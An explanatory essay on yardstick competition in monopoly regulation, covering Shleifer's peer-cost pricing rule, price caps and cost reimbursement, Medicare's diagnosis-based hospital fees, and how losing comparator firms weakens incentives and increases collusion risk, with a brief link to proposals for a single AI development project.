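# Yardstick competition and the loss of benchmarks when only one firm exists

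## What a regulator cannot see in a monopoly

Yardstick competition is a way of regulating monopolies by comparing them with one another. A regulator who oversees twenty regional water companies can judge each company's spending against that of the other nineteen, even though households cannot switch companies. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) gave the idea its modern form, in which the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, already paid hospitals in much the same way. Regulators of British water companies and American local telephone carriers have since used versions of yardstick competition.

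Yardstick competition needs more than one firm. Each merger removes a firm that regulators could use for comparison, and some proposals for a joint international AI project would leave a single organisation training the most capable AI models. How much the loss of comparison matters depends on what a regulator can find out about a firm with no peers. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly in the context of utilities.

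### Why one firm, and why regulate it

Some services are cheapest when one firm supplies everybody in an area. A water main costs nearly the same to lay whether every house in the street connects or only half do, so a second network would raise bills a great deal without improving the water. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), in *Jean Tirole*, its account of the work behind that year's economics prize, gives water mains, railway tracks and power lines as examples of such natural monopolies. In other cases the law keeps rivals out, as it often does with hospitals.

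A monopoly that sets its own prices will usually charge too much and supply too little. Ordering it to charge only what one more unit costs to produce can make it lose money. Pumping one more litre of water costs almost nothing, so a water company that charged only that much could never pay for its pipes, and taxpayers would have to cover the loss.

Governments therefore look for a price in between, which is an old aim. Roosevelt (1932), in *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, quoted the seventeenth-century English judge Lord Hale, who held that a ferry operator must keep his boat in order and "take but reasonable toll". To set a reasonable toll, a judge has to know what it ought to cost to run the ferry, and the ferryman knows that best.

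### Two things out of sight

Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, distinguishes two things a regulator wants to know but can't observe. The first is how low the firm's costs could be, which depends on its technology, its input prices, and whether its customers live in a dense city or are scattered across farmland. The second is how hard its managers work to lower costs. Managers find this effort tiresome and, other things equal, would rather make less of it.

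The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole put both into one line in 1986:

C = β − e

C is the cost the firm incurs. β (beta) is what that cost would be without any special effort by the managers, and e is the amount their effort saves. The regulator can audit C but cannot see β or e. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, call the problem of not seeing β "hidden information" and the problem of not seeing e "hidden action"; the older names, from insurance, are adverse selection and moral hazard. The firm knows both numbers and has a reason to hide them, because it gets a higher price if it can persuade the regulator that its β is high.

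Suppose a water company that serves one town spent £100 per household last year and £110 this year. A regulator who sees only these totals cannot tell why spending rose. The price of electricity, which the company uses heavily for pumping, may have gone up. That would be a common shock, a change in conditions that affects all comparable firms alike. The cause may instead be local, such as a dry summer that cracked the clay soil under the town and broke the pipes. Or the managers may have stopped chasing leaks and renewed a bad contract because they didn't bother to negotiate, which economists call slack.

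Auditors can catch false invoices and confirm that the company spent the money, but the accounts don't show what a well-run company would have spent in the same town in the same year. The regulator can ask the managers, but they will cite factors such as electricity and clay soil to explain their costs.

A regulator can also misread a monopoly's steady costs. Suppose a new sensor makes leaks much cheaper to find, but the regulator has never heard of it. A company that ignores the sensor and keeps spending £100 appears to have controlled its costs, when it has missed a saving.

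### Reimbursing costs or capping the price

A regulator in this position has two simple ways to pay the firm, and each one deals with half of the problem. Joskow writes both as cases of a single formula:

R = a + (1 − b)C

R is the revenue the regulator allows, a is a fixed sum, and b is the share of any saving that the firm keeps.

Under cost reimbursement, a and b are both zero, so the firm receives whatever it spends. It makes no excess profit, whatever its β. But if its managers save £1, its revenue also falls by £1, so they gain nothing from the effort of cutting costs, and customers pay for the slack.

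Under a price cap, the opposite case, the regulator fixes the price in advance for some years, so b is 1 and the firm keeps every pound it saves. This gives managers a full incentive to cut costs, but the right level for the cap is hard to know. Suppose the regulator thinks good management could bring the water company's £110 down to £80, but also that the company may already be as well run as its pipes allow. A cap of £80 might bankrupt the town's only supplier, so the regulator sets £110. If £80 was possible all along, the company makes an extra £30 per household. Economists call this extra profit, which comes from knowing more than the regulator, an information rent.

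Values of b between 0 and 1 are a compromise. With a at £55 and b at one half, a company whose costs stay at £110 still breaks even, while one that cuts them to £80 receives £95, so customers and the company gain £15 each. The drawback is weaker effort. Managers will cut costs only until saving another pound takes b pounds' worth of trouble, and with b at one half they stop well before they have made all the possible savings.

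Laffont and Tirole found that letting the firm choose from a menu works better than any single compromise. Joskow gives a simple version with two options, a tough cap or full reimbursement. The regulator might offer the water company a cap of £95 or, if it can't survive on that, its actual costs. A company able to reach £80 takes the cap, provided £15 per household is worth the effort to its managers, and customers pay £95 instead of the £110 they would have paid under the safe cap. A company that can't get below £110 takes reimbursement and survives, though its managers then have little reason to cut costs. The menu needs no second firm, but it still leaves a rent with the low-cost company and slack in the high-cost one, because the regulator is working around its ignorance without reducing it.

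The best balance between reimbursing costs and capping prices depends on the industry. Armstrong and Sappington consider two extremes for a regulator who can set prices but can't pay subsidies. If a firm can do nothing about its costs, there is no effort to encourage, and pure reimbursement is best. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, an inaccurate price does little damage, and a pure cap is best. They also note that a company under a cap pays in full for any improvement in quality but can't charge for it, so it will tend to supply too little. Regulators often add explicit rewards and penalties for service.

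In practice the two methods overlap. After Britain privatised its utilities, it let prices rise by retail price inflation minus a set percentage, written RPI − X, and reset the cap about every five years in the light of what the companies had actually spent. Joskow reports that the companies made their largest savings early in each period and eased off as the next review came near, apparently because low costs just before a review would lead to a low cap after it. This is the ratchet effect, a reluctance to do well now because good results will lead to a harder target later. The Nobel Prize's summary for lay readers, *Market power and regulation* (2014), explains that a regulator without a credible long-term contract does better to offer weaker incentives and learn the firm's costs gradually.

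About a decade after his earlier survey, Joskow examined American electricity distributors and found no state that relied on a simple price cap alone. Typical schemes combined caps with profit sharing and reviews of actual costs every three to five years. He calls the choice between price caps and cost reimbursement a false dichotomy. The evidence supports him, since a cap that regulators periodically reset to match costs partly reimburses those costs after a delay.

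### A second company next door

Suppose a neighbouring water company serves a similar town and buys electricity on the same market. If its cost per household also rose by about £10, the likely cause is dearer electricity rather than poor management. If its cost rose by only £2, the other £8 of the first company's increase must come from something particular to that company or its town. In terms of the formula, part of β is common to both firms and cancels when the regulator subtracts one firm's cost from the other's. The remaining difference combines local conditions and effort, which the regulator can't separate using one neighbour unless its soil and pipes are much the same. Joskow describes statistical methods for adjusting for such differences when there are enough firms. Comparison also helps with the unfamiliar sensor, because the regulator need not know the cheapest way to supply water,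 as Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) point out in *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau. If one company adopts the sensor and its costs fall, the regulator can see what the other could have done. But if both companies are equally slack, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Three things called a yardstick

The term "yardstick competition" is older than Shleifer's theory. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard note that until the 1970s it referred to a state-owned firm operating alongside private ones and serving as the measure for them. Roosevelt used "yardstick" in this sense in a 1932 speech, as governor of New York and candidate for president. He argued that inspection and supervision could not always secure a fair deal from a monopoly, and promised that four federal power developments, on the St. Lawrence, the Colorado and the Columbia rivers and at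 Muscle Shoals in Alabama, would each be "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, took over Muscle Shoals the following year. Roosevelt also thought towns should have the right to set up their own electricity service if the private one treated them badly, and that the mere existence of that right would usually keep rates down. A public yardstick of this kind therefore shows what power costs to produce and threatens the private company with replacement.

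Yardstick competition in Shleifer's sense involves no public firm and no threat of replacement, and the firms may never compete for customers. The regulator compares them and makes each firm's earnings depend on the result.

Political economists also apply yardstick competition to elections, with voters making the comparison. *Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1992) models citizens who see their taxes rise and, like the water regulator, can't tell whether services have become more expensive to provide or are being run wastefully. If a neighbouring state faces the same costs and its taxes rise less, the governor can't blame costs. In the simplest version of the model, where cost shocks hit both states identically, a bad governor can pass off waste as a cost shock only if the neighbour's governor is bad too. If half of all governors are bad, the comparison halves the chance that a bad one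 gets away with it; if only one in ten is bad, it cuts that chance by nine-tenths. In the paper's data on American governors between 1960 and 1989, governors were more likely to lose office when their own state's taxes rose and less likely to when neighbouring states' taxes rose. The raw correlations with losing office were weak, at roughly 0.15 and −0.10, as one would expect when so much besides taxes affects elections.

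Writers still mix or stretch the senses of "yardstick competition". In *Yardstick Competition and Spatial Spillovers of Economic Infrastructure*, Mouaha, Ndikwa and Abba Yadou (2026) distinguish comparison by voters from "top-down" comparison, in which a central government ties its grants to relative results. They trace the top-down kind to Shleifer and looked for it in the infrastructure spending, mostly on roads, of Cameroon's ten regions. When neighbouring regions spent 10 per cent more, a region spent roughly 0.4 per cent more. The effect is small, and roads that cross regional borders might produce it even if nobody compares the regions.

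To a regulator, a "benchmark" is any reference point for judging a firm, such as a neighbour's costs, the firm's own costs five years ago or an engineer's estimate. Artificial intelligence researchers usually mean a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score a model. A plainer name for such a set is "capability test" if it measures what the model can do, or "safety test" if it measures how far people can trust the model not to cause harm. Like the water company's £110, a score of 80 per cent on a capability test may be accurate without showing whether the developer did well, because that depends on what a different developer could have achieved with the same money and computing power.

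## Shleifer's mechanism: paying each firm by its peers' costs

A regulator can learn a good deal about a water company from a neighbour's accounts, but the company has little reason to care until the comparison affects its income. In Shleifer's model, the comparison determines all of its income. The model has several firms with the same technology and the same demand, each the only supplier in its own town. A firm that spends z on lowering its costs, for instance by hiring crews to find leaks, can supply one unit of water at a cost of c(z). This unit cost falls as z rises, though each extra pound lowers it by less than the one before.

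This spending appears in the accounts, unlike the managers' effort e in Laffont and Tirole's equation, so the regulator can audit both z and the unit cost in every town. It can't observe the function c(z), which gives the unit cost the company would have had if it had spent more or less. In Armstrong and Sappington's restatement of the model, the regulator doesn't know the demand curve either.

### What an all-knowing planner would choose

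A planner who knew everything would set two conditions:

p = c(z)  and  −c′(z)·q = 1

The first condition sets the price p equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. If a unit costs £15 to supply and somebody would pay £16 for it, that person should have it, but a price of £17 would prevent that. Under the second condition, the planner spends on lowering costs until the last pound saves exactly one pound. The slope c′(z) is the change in unit cost from one more pound of spending, and q is the number of units the town uses. The slope is negative, so the minus sign in −c′(z)·q makes the saving positive. If −c′(z)·q were 3, another pound spent on leak crews would save £3 on the town's water, and the planner would spend it.

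A price equal to unit cost leaves nothing to pay for the leak crews, so the planner also gives the firm a lump sum equal to z.

### The rule

Shleifer's regulator can't calculate any of this, because it doesn't know c(z). Instead it looks at the other firms. With N firms in all, it sets for firm i

pᵢ = the average unit cost of the other N − 1 firms

Tᵢ = the average spending of the other N − 1 firms

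where Tᵢ is the lump sum. These averages describe a shadow firm, an imaginary rival built from everybody's results except those of firm i. Firm i's profit is then

(pᵢ − c(zᵢ))·q + Tᵢ − zᵢ

Firm i cannot change pᵢ or Tᵢ, which depend only on other firms' accounts. It controls only its own running costs, c(zᵢ)·q, and its own spending, zᵢ. To maximise its profit, it minimises the sum of the two by spending until the last pound spent cuts running costs by a pound, which is the planner's second condition.

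The first condition follows because the firms are alike, so they all solve the same problem, choose the same z and end up with the same unit cost. The shadow firm's unit cost then equals each firm's own. The price therefore equals unit cost, the lump sum equals what each firm spent, and every firm earns zero profit. No firm keeps an information rent, whereas the low-cost company kept one under the menu of a tough cap or full reimbursement.

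A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its peers do when demand is fixed, but it depends on them a little when customers buy less at higher prices. If its peers let their costs run high, the firm's price is high, so it sells fewer units and gains less from making each one cheaper. Armstrong and Sappington report that the efficient outcome is still the only equilibrium in which all the firms behave alike. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

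### Ten units of water

Suppose each town uses 10 units whatever the price, and a company that spends £z on cutting costs can supply each unit for c(z) = 20 − √z pounds. A company that spends nothing supplies each unit for £20, or £200 in total. One that spends £25 lowers its unit cost to £15, so its total cost is £150 + £25 = £175. This is the lowest possible total, because at z = 25 another pound of spending saves about 10p on each unit, or £1 across all ten.

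Suppose the company's peers have all found this optimum. The company then receives £15 a unit and a lump sum of £25, so its revenue is £175 whatever it does.

| Company's spending | Its unit cost | Its total cost | Its revenue | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20 | £200 | £175 | −£25 |
| £9 | £17 | £179 | £175 | −£4 |
| £25 | £15 | £175 | £175 | £0 |
| £49 | £13 | £179 | £175 | −£4 |

The company that does nothing loses £25. The one that spends £49 has the cheapest water in the table but still loses £4, because the improvement cost more than it was worth.

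If all the companies start out slack, they won't stay that way unless they have agreed among themselves to do so. Suppose three companies all spend nothing on cutting costs. Each has a shadow firm with a unit cost of £20 and no spending, so each receives £200 and breaks even. If one of them spends £25, its total costs, including that £25, fall to £175 while its revenue stays at £200, so it makes £25. The other two now each face a shadow firm that averages one efficient company and one slack one. Each receives £17.50 a unit plus a lump sum of £12.50, a total of £187.50, and loses £12.50 because its costs are still £200.

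The leader's £25 gain equals the other two companies' combined loss. With identical firms and fixed demand, gains and losses cancel because each company's costs enter the other companies' payments with weights that add to one. Customers across all the towns therefore pay what the industry spends, as they would under cost reimbursement, while each company faces a price it can't influence, as it would under a price cap. The price also adjusts to common shocks. If more expensive electricity adds £2 to every company's unit cost, the price rises from £15 to £17 without any company having to justify an increase, whereas under a fixed cap of £15 each company would lose £20.

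### Letting a firm lose money

The slack company loses its £25 only if the regulator allows it to. Suppose the company warns that it will go bankrupt, and the regulator, worried about the town's water supply, raises its revenue to £200 to cover its costs. Managers who did nothing to cut costs then end up with the same zero profit as managers who worked hard, despite working less. Once enough other companies notice and expect a rescue too, the average unit cost rises back towards £20 and the regulator is reimbursing costs again.

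If the firms believe the regulator will let them lose money, it never has to, because they all break even at the efficient outcome. But firms may not believe this when each is its town's only supplier. A bankrupt firm's town need not lose its water, because a new owner can take over the pipes, but few officials would want to explain that to residents.

Local bad luck, which the simple model leaves out, makes it even harder for the regulator to be firm. If a drought adds £2 to the unit cost in one town only, that company loses £20 however well it is managed, and the regulator may not be able to tell whether it deserved the loss. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that the full rule puts too much risk on risk-averse firms, and that the regulator should tie their payment only partly to their peers' results. They cite a 1984 paper by Dilip Mookherjee, which found that one agent's reward should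 depend on another's performance whenever luck affects both in related ways.

### When peers disappear

Shleifer leaves a firm's own costs out of its yardstick. A simpler scheme would pay every firm the industry average, with its own costs included. *Yardstick competition*, the Dutch study, warns that this choice may matter a great deal for incentives, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. If a firm is one of N in the average and lowers its costs by £1, the average falls by 1/N of a pound, and so does the firm's revenue. It keeps

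1 − 1/N

of each pound it saves. With twenty firms that is 95p, with three it is 67p, and with two it is 50p. With one firm it is nothing, because the industry average is simply that firm's own cost. The scheme has become cost reimbursement. The firm's share of its savings, Joskow's b, has fallen from nearly 1 to 0 without anybody changing the rules.

How much harm this does depends on whether the accounts record the spending on cutting costs. If they do, and the regulator averages that spending too, the firm bears the same fraction of its spending as it keeps of its savings. Its best choice in the example is still £25 as long as it has at least one peer, but its incentive to make that choice is weaker. The amount it loses by doing nothing falls from £25 to £16.67 with three firms and £12.50 with two.

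Some of the effort of cutting costs doesn't appear in the accounts, such as the evenings managers spend renegotiating contracts. Suppose all of z is effort of this kind, and managers mind it as much as losing z pounds. Then, as with Joskow's b, the smaller the share of the savings they keep, the sooner they stop cutting costs.

| Firms in the average | Share of savings kept | Effort chosen (z) | Unit cost | Total cost, including effort |
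|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | £22.56 | £15.25 | £175.06 |
| 3 | 67% | £11.11 | £16.67 | £177.78 |
| 2 | 50% | £6.25 | £17.50 | £181.25 |
| 1 | 0% | £0 | £20.00 | £200.00 |

With N firms, the cost of supplying a town exceeds the ideal £175 by £25/N². Going from twenty firms to three adds less than £3 to that cost, while going from two to one adds £18.75, three-quarters of the £25 wasted under a single firm. The amounts are specific to this example, but the last merger does the most damage to incentives whatever the figures.

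Shleifer's own rule is less affected by a fall in the number of firms, until only one is left. With two firms, each one's price is the other's cost, so each keeps every pound it saves. In theory, two identical firms have as strong an incentive to cut costs as twenty. In practice, two firms can collude more easily than twenty, and an unusual firm distorts a benchmark based on one firm far more than an average of nineteen. With a single firm, the rule can't be applied because there are no other firms' costs to average.

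### Earlier work, and a version that compares claims

The idea of judging people by their peers' results predates Shleifer. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, credits two papers from 1982, one by Stanley Baiman and Joel Demski and one by Bengt Holmström, followed in 1983 by Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz. This work dealt with incentives in general, such as those an employer gives its staff. An employer who compares salesmen can allow for a recession much as the regulator allows for higher electricity prices. Shleifer applied the same reasoning to regulated prices, and his regulator doesn't need even a rough estimate of the firms' cost function.

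In 1984 Demski and Sappington analysed a different kind of comparison, in which firms report their costs and each report serves as a check on the others. Take two water companies whose costs may be £80 or £110 per household. The second company's cost is £80 three times in four when the first's is £80, but only one time in four when the first's is £110. The regulator pays each company the cost it claims, but a company that claims £110 gets £15 more if the other also claims £110 and £45 less if the other claims £80.

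An honest high-cost company gets the bonus three times in four and pays the penalty the other time, so it breaks even on average. A low-cost company that claims £110 gains £30 on the price, but it pays the penalty three times in four and on average loses that £30 again. It therefore gains nothing by lying, and the regulator doesn't need to audit anyone.

Armstrong and Sappington stress that even a slight link between the firms' costs is enough in theory. But a weaker link requires a larger bonus and penalty. If the second firm's costs are low 55 per cent of the time when the first's are low and 45 per cent when they are high, the bonus has to be £135 and the penalty £165, for firms whose costs are £110 at most. Honest firms would sometimes have to pay that penalty, so this scheme too needs a regulator who is willing to let a blameless firm lose money. Both firms might also exaggerate their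 costs, and then neither report would show that the other was false.

Comparison can also discourage firms from developing ideas that others can copy. Suppose one company finds a better way to detect leaks, which cuts its unit cost by £1, and its peers copy enough of the method to cut theirs by 50p. Under Shleifer's rule the inventor's price equals its peers' cost, so it falls by 50p. The inventor keeps half of its own saving and gets none of its peers' savings. If the peers copied the method perfectly, it would keep nothing, and a plain price cap would have given it a stronger incentive to do the research. Armstrong and Sappington add that where ideas spread like this, and the regulator can't promise in advance to limit its use of comparison, society can be worse off than if the regulator had no power to compare.

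### Firms that are not identical

No two water companies are identical, so Shleifer extended the mechanism to firms with differences that the regulator can observe. Suppose pumping water uphill adds £3 to the cost of every unit. If a hill town's company had all its peers on the plain, it would get a price of £15 when the lowest cost it could achieve was £18, and would lose £30 on its ten units. A company on the plain whose peers were all in the hills would make £30 without being any more efficient. The regulator can correct for this by adding £3 to the cost of each plain peer before averaging to set a hill company's price, and subtracting £3 from the cost of each hill peer when setting a plain company's price.

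Most differences between companies are matters of degree, so the regulator can plot the peers' unit costs against a characteristic such as the number of customers per kilometre of pipe, fit a line, and read off the price for the density of the company's town. The company must not be able to alter this characteristic. If the regulator allowed more money for old pipes, for example, companies would have a reason not to replace them.

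Not every regulator can pay a lump sum, either. The Dutch study gives the usual alternative, which is to set the price at the shadow firm's average total cost. In the example, that is £17.50 (£175 divided by ten units). This changes nothing if demand is fixed, but if demand depends on price, someone who would have paid £16 for a unit that costs £15 goes without.

### Medicare's fee per diagnosis

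Shleifer's own example was Medicare, which covers older and disabled Americans. Until 1983 it paid hospitals what they spent, and their costs rose much faster than prices in general. From October 1983 it paid a fixed fee for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis. *Impact of the Medicare prospective payment system for hospitals* (Guterman and Dobson, 1986) describes how the new system worked and what happened in its first year.

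Medicare sorts patients into roughly 500 diagnosis-related groups, each made up of cases that need similar amounts of care. To set the fee, it takes the average cost of a Medicare stay, adjusts it for local wages, and multiplies it by a weight for the patient's group. If the average were $3,000 and local wages raised it to $3,300, a hospital would get $6,600 for a patient in a group with a weight of 2. The hospital gets the same fee whether the patient stays four days or fourteen, and it keeps or loses the difference between the fee and its costs.

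This is the version of the mechanism without a separate lump sum. It suits hospitals better than water because patients don't pay the fee, so a fee above the cost of one more case turns few of them away. The groups and the wage adjustment serve the same purpose as the £3 for hills. Medicare also pays extra to teaching hospitals and for exceptionally long or expensive cases.

By September 1984 the system covered 5,405 hospitals. If each counts equally, a hospital that saves a dollar lowers the average by less than a fiftieth of a cent, so including its own costs in the average hardly matters. The ratchet effect also nearly disappears, because a hospital that economises this year can't noticeably lower its own fee for next year. If all of them economise, though, fees can come down and taxpayers benefit.

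Medicare phased in the rule. In the first year, 75 per cent of a typical hospital's rate came from its own past costs, and that share was to shrink in steps to nothing. Because those costs were already in the past, a hospital still kept what it saved. Medicare made a lasting exception for the 304 hospitals it recognised as the only reasonable source of care in their area. It planned to keep basing 75 per cent of their rate on their own past costs, and offered them extra money during the transition if they lost patients through no fault of their own. The government was evidently less willing to let a hospital lose money where patients had nowhere else to go.

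The first year's figures appear to fit the model's predictions. The average Medicare stay in short-stay hospitals fell by 9 per cent, from 10.0 days to 9.1. No earlier annual drop had reached 4 per cent, and the existing trend would have brought the average only to 9.6. Hospital staffing fell by 2 per cent. Admissions fell by 1.7 per cent, though many people had expected them to rise because each one now brought in a fee. Tangerås reports that the average stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985. In the Dutch study it fell from 10.6 days in 1980 to 8.1 in 1993, also about a quarter, so most of the shortening seems to have come early.

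Hospitals did well out of the change at first. In a 1984 sample, Medicare's payments exceeded the operating costs of treating its patients by 14 per cent on average, far above the model's zero profit. One reason is that the yardstick was based on costs from years when hospitals were wasteful, so it was easy to beat. Medicare had also deliberately made some early allowances generous, and hospitals gained partly by recording diagnoses differently. Even so, 18 per cent of all American hospitals ran a deficit that year, many of them small rural hospitals or public hospitals in cities with large numbers of uninsured patients.

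It is harder to say how much of the shortening the fees caused. Nearly every eligible hospital joined within a year, so Guterman and Dobson had no unreformed hospitals for comparison. Sloan, Morrisey and Valvona (1988), in *Effects of the Medicare Prospective Payment System on Hospital Cost Containment*, point to evidence that stays changed by about as much for patients whom Medicare didn't cover. Either something else was shortening everyone's stay, or hospitals changed their habits for all patients once Medicare's money depended on it. They also mention signs that the reform had pushed other insurers to control costs. Newhouse and Byrne (1988), in *Did Medicare's Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall*, counted all Medicare patients, not only those in short-stay hospitals, and found that the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984. More patients were staying over 60 days,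 in a pattern that fits hospitals moving their longest cases to institutions outside the system. By 1985 the overall average was below its 1981 level, so these moves can't explain all of the shortening.

Hospitals also responded to the costs the fee left out. At first it covered only running costs, such as wages, while Medicare went on reimbursing spending on buildings and equipment. A hospital that replaced a nurse's time with a machine therefore kept the saving on wages and passed on the bill for the machine. Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, compared hospitals by how much of their work had come from Medicare before the reform, and found substantial increases in capital relative to labour as the new fees came in. The hospitals with more at stake changed more, which is good evidence that payment rules change what hospitals do. It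 also shows that firms have reason to shift spending to the costs a yardstick doesn't cover.

Later reforms elsewhere allow a cleaner test. A 2025 Chinese study, *Impacts of DRG point-based payment system on healthcare resource utilization*, followed a pilot of payment by diagnosis group and used patients from outside the area as the comparison. Costs per case for local patients fell by 9.7 per cent relative to that group, and length of stay fell by 6.5 per cent. Coulam (1991) reviewed the American research in *Medicare's prospective payment system* and judged that most of the intended effects on costs and intensity of care had occurred, but that fundamental questions about the policy's effectiveness and fairness remained open.

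Shleifer's model can't show whether patients got worse care. As Brigitte Dormont explains in Dormont and Milcent (2018), *Competition between Hospitals*, it assumes that hospitals are alike, that patients with the same condition are alike, and that the quality of care is fixed, so any difference in cost must be waste. A real hospital can also cut costs by sending patients home too soon. Medicare set up independent review bodies to watch for this, and they or similar reviewers had looked at more than 1.1 million admissions by September 1984. The Dutch study cites research by RAND, an American research institute, that found no harm to patients overall and better care for most groups. Tangerås suggests that quality might hold up because a hospital that earns a fee for every admission gains from a good reputation, if patients choose on that basis.

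England and France brought in payment by diagnosis in 2003 and 2004. Dormont describes why many economists now favour mixing the fixed fee with partial reimbursement of actual costs, which puts Joskow's b somewhere between 0 and 1. A pure fixed fee underpays a hospital whose costs are high because its patients are sicker in ways the diagnosis groups don't capture. The mixture protects that hospital but also pays for some waste. France goes further and pays public and private hospitals at different rates, so a private hospital's costs never serve as a yardstick for a public one, even though the two have good reason to compete for the same patients.

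## What makes another firm a usable comparator

Any regulator who uses yardstick competition has to decide which firms are similar enough to compare. France, for example, in effect treats public and private hospitals as too different by paying them at different rates. For firms to be comparable, the Dutch study *Yardstick competition* requires that the sector contain several of them and that they use largely similar technology.

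A usable comparator is a firm that faces mostly the same shocks as the regulated firm and whose lasting differences from it the regulator can measure. Similar technology matters because it makes the firms' costs move together, even if their levels differ. A water company in the hills is a good comparator for one on the plain if its costs are a steady £3 a unit higher, because the regulator can subtract the difference. A company that spends the same as the plain company this year is a poor comparator if its water flows down from springs and it hardly uses pumps, while the plain company pumps its water. If electricity prices rise, the plain company's costs will rise much more, and the regulator may wrongly blame its managers.

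Differences in past investment are among the hardest to measure. If one company renewed its mains twenty years ago and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour now spends more on repairs, and nobody knows exactly how much of the extra spending is due to the old pipes. The Dutch study offers no easy solution. The regulator can sometimes correct for the difference, but some firms' histories differ too much for them to be comparable.

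### Four requirements

Comparability is one of four requirements in the Dutch study. Another is a market failure, usually a monopoly with little reason to cut its costs, since otherwise there is no case for regulating. A third is that the firms have private information about their costs, which the regulator lacks, and that this information overlaps between firms. Without that overlap, the regulator could learn nothing from one company's accounts about what another could achieve.

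The fourth requirement is verifiability. The regulator must be able to observe demand, costs and profits, and both the figures and the comparison must stand up in court, because a firm that loses money may sue. Regional monopolies such as water companies and hospitals usually meet all four requirements. Even then, yardstick competition is worth using only if its benefits exceed its costs and no other form of regulation would do better.

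### How much noise a comparison removes

The value of a comparator can be worked out by splitting Laffont and Tirole's β into two parts:

C = θ + ε − e

As before, θ (theta) is the common shock, ε (epsilon) is local luck such as a dry summer, and e is effort, all measured from the cost that the regulator expected. The regulator wants to know e, so θ and ε are noise. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. Var(θ) is the variance of the common shock, and σ² is the variance of each firm's luck, which we assume is independent of other firms' luck.

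For a firm judged alone, the noise is

Var(θ) + σ²

Now subtract the average cost of the firm's N − 1 peers. The common shock θ is in every firm's cost, so it cancels. The peers bring in luck of their own, but good and bad luck partly offset each other, so the variance of their average is only σ²/(N − 1). Variances of unrelated quantities add up even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so the noise is now

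σ² + σ²/(N − 1)

Comparison has replaced Var(θ) with σ²/(N − 1). It helps only if

Var(θ) > σ²/(N − 1)

In other words, common shocks must vary more than the average of the peers' luck.

Suppose local luck typically moves a water company's cost by £4 per household, so σ² is 16. If common shocks typically move it by £6, Var(θ) is 36 and the noise variance for a company judged alone is 52. Subtracting one neighbour's cost reduces this to 32. If common shocks typically move cost by only £2, Var(θ) is 4 and the noise variance for a company judged alone is 20, so subtracting one neighbour's cost makes the judgement worse by raising the variance to 32. Subtracting the average cost of four peers would bring it back to 20.

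The regulator can avoid this harm by subtracting only part of the peer average. The share that leaves the least noise is

w = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + σ²/(N − 1))

With two firms and small common shocks, w is one-fifth, and the noise falls slightly, from 20 to 19.2.

| Firms | Noise, whole peer average subtracted | Noise, best share subtracted, £6 common shocks | Noise, best share subtracted, £2 common shocks |
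|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| 1 | no peers | 52.0 | 20.0 |

Because the regulator can always give a comparison zero weight, a comparison with the right weight never adds noise. Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that competition between agents is useful only as a way of extracting information. If companies share no common shocks, the best weight is zero, and a contest between them would only reward luck. Magill and Quinzii (2006) describe the standard result that, under suitable assumptions about how the shocks are distributed, the peers' average contains everything their performance can show about the common shock, so the regulator doesn't need to study each peer separately.

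Each extra peer reduces the noise by less than the one before. With £6 common shocks and the whole average subtracted, going from ten firms to five adds 2.2 to the noise variance, and going from five to two adds 12. Losing a peer adds at most σ²/2, here 8, as long as another remains. Losing the last peer adds Var(θ) − σ², here 20, which grows without limit as the common shocks get larger.

The difference matters when a regulator has to decide whether to blame a company's managers for high costs. If all managers work as hard as the regulator expects and luck is normally distributed, then with £6 common shocks a company will exceed its own expected cost by £10 about one year in 12. It will exceed a single neighbour's cost by £10 about one year in 26, and the average of nine peers about one year in 110. A £10 overrun is therefore weak evidence against a company judged alone, but a £10 gap above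 the average of nine peers is strong evidence.

### When the compared firms cooperate

The calculation depends on each firm deciding for itself how hard to work. If all the companies quietly agree not to chase leaks, the regulator subtracts out their shared slack along with the common shock.

The companies gain less from this than an ordinary cartel would. With fixed demand, payments under Shleifer's rule add up to what the industry spends, so total profit is zero however high the companies push their costs. Only the managers benefit, because their jobs are easier. To make money, the companies have to falsify their accounts. If each spends £80 and reports £110, each keeps £30. This is illegal, but a regulator may be unable to detect it, let alone prove it.

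In *Collusion under yardstick competition* (2004), Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues tested how readily people collude under such a scheme. They paired students for 50 rounds, with each student running a monopoly. In every round, the students chose a unit cost between 0 and 25, learned their price cap and set a price. They earned their firm's profit plus a bonus for slack, which was largest at a cost of 20. The cap was the other firm's cost for 16 pairs, as in Shleifer's rule, and the average of both firms' costs for 13 pairs.

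| | Cap is the other firm's cost | Cap is the average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost if neither colludes | 4 | 13.1 |
| Predicted earnings per round if neither colludes | 144 | 353 |
| Earnings per round if both choose a cost of 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Earnings in the round when one student breaks the agreement | 544 | 441 |
| Pairs colluding perfectly in more than half the rounds | 56% | under 20% |
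| Average welfare achieved, as a share of the maximum | 76% | 88% |

A cost of 4 was best for society, so without collusion Shleifer's rule should have done much better than the average. But the students also had far more to gain by cooperating under that rule, because cooperation raised their earnings from 144 to 400. By round 40 their average cost was 18.4 and welfare was 76 per cent, barely above the 73 per cent that full collusion would have produced. Costs fell again in the last few rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to protect. Potters and colleagues suggest that the rule also makes offers of cooperation easier to recognise, because a student who raises her cost under it helps only the other firm, whereas under the average she also raises her own cap.

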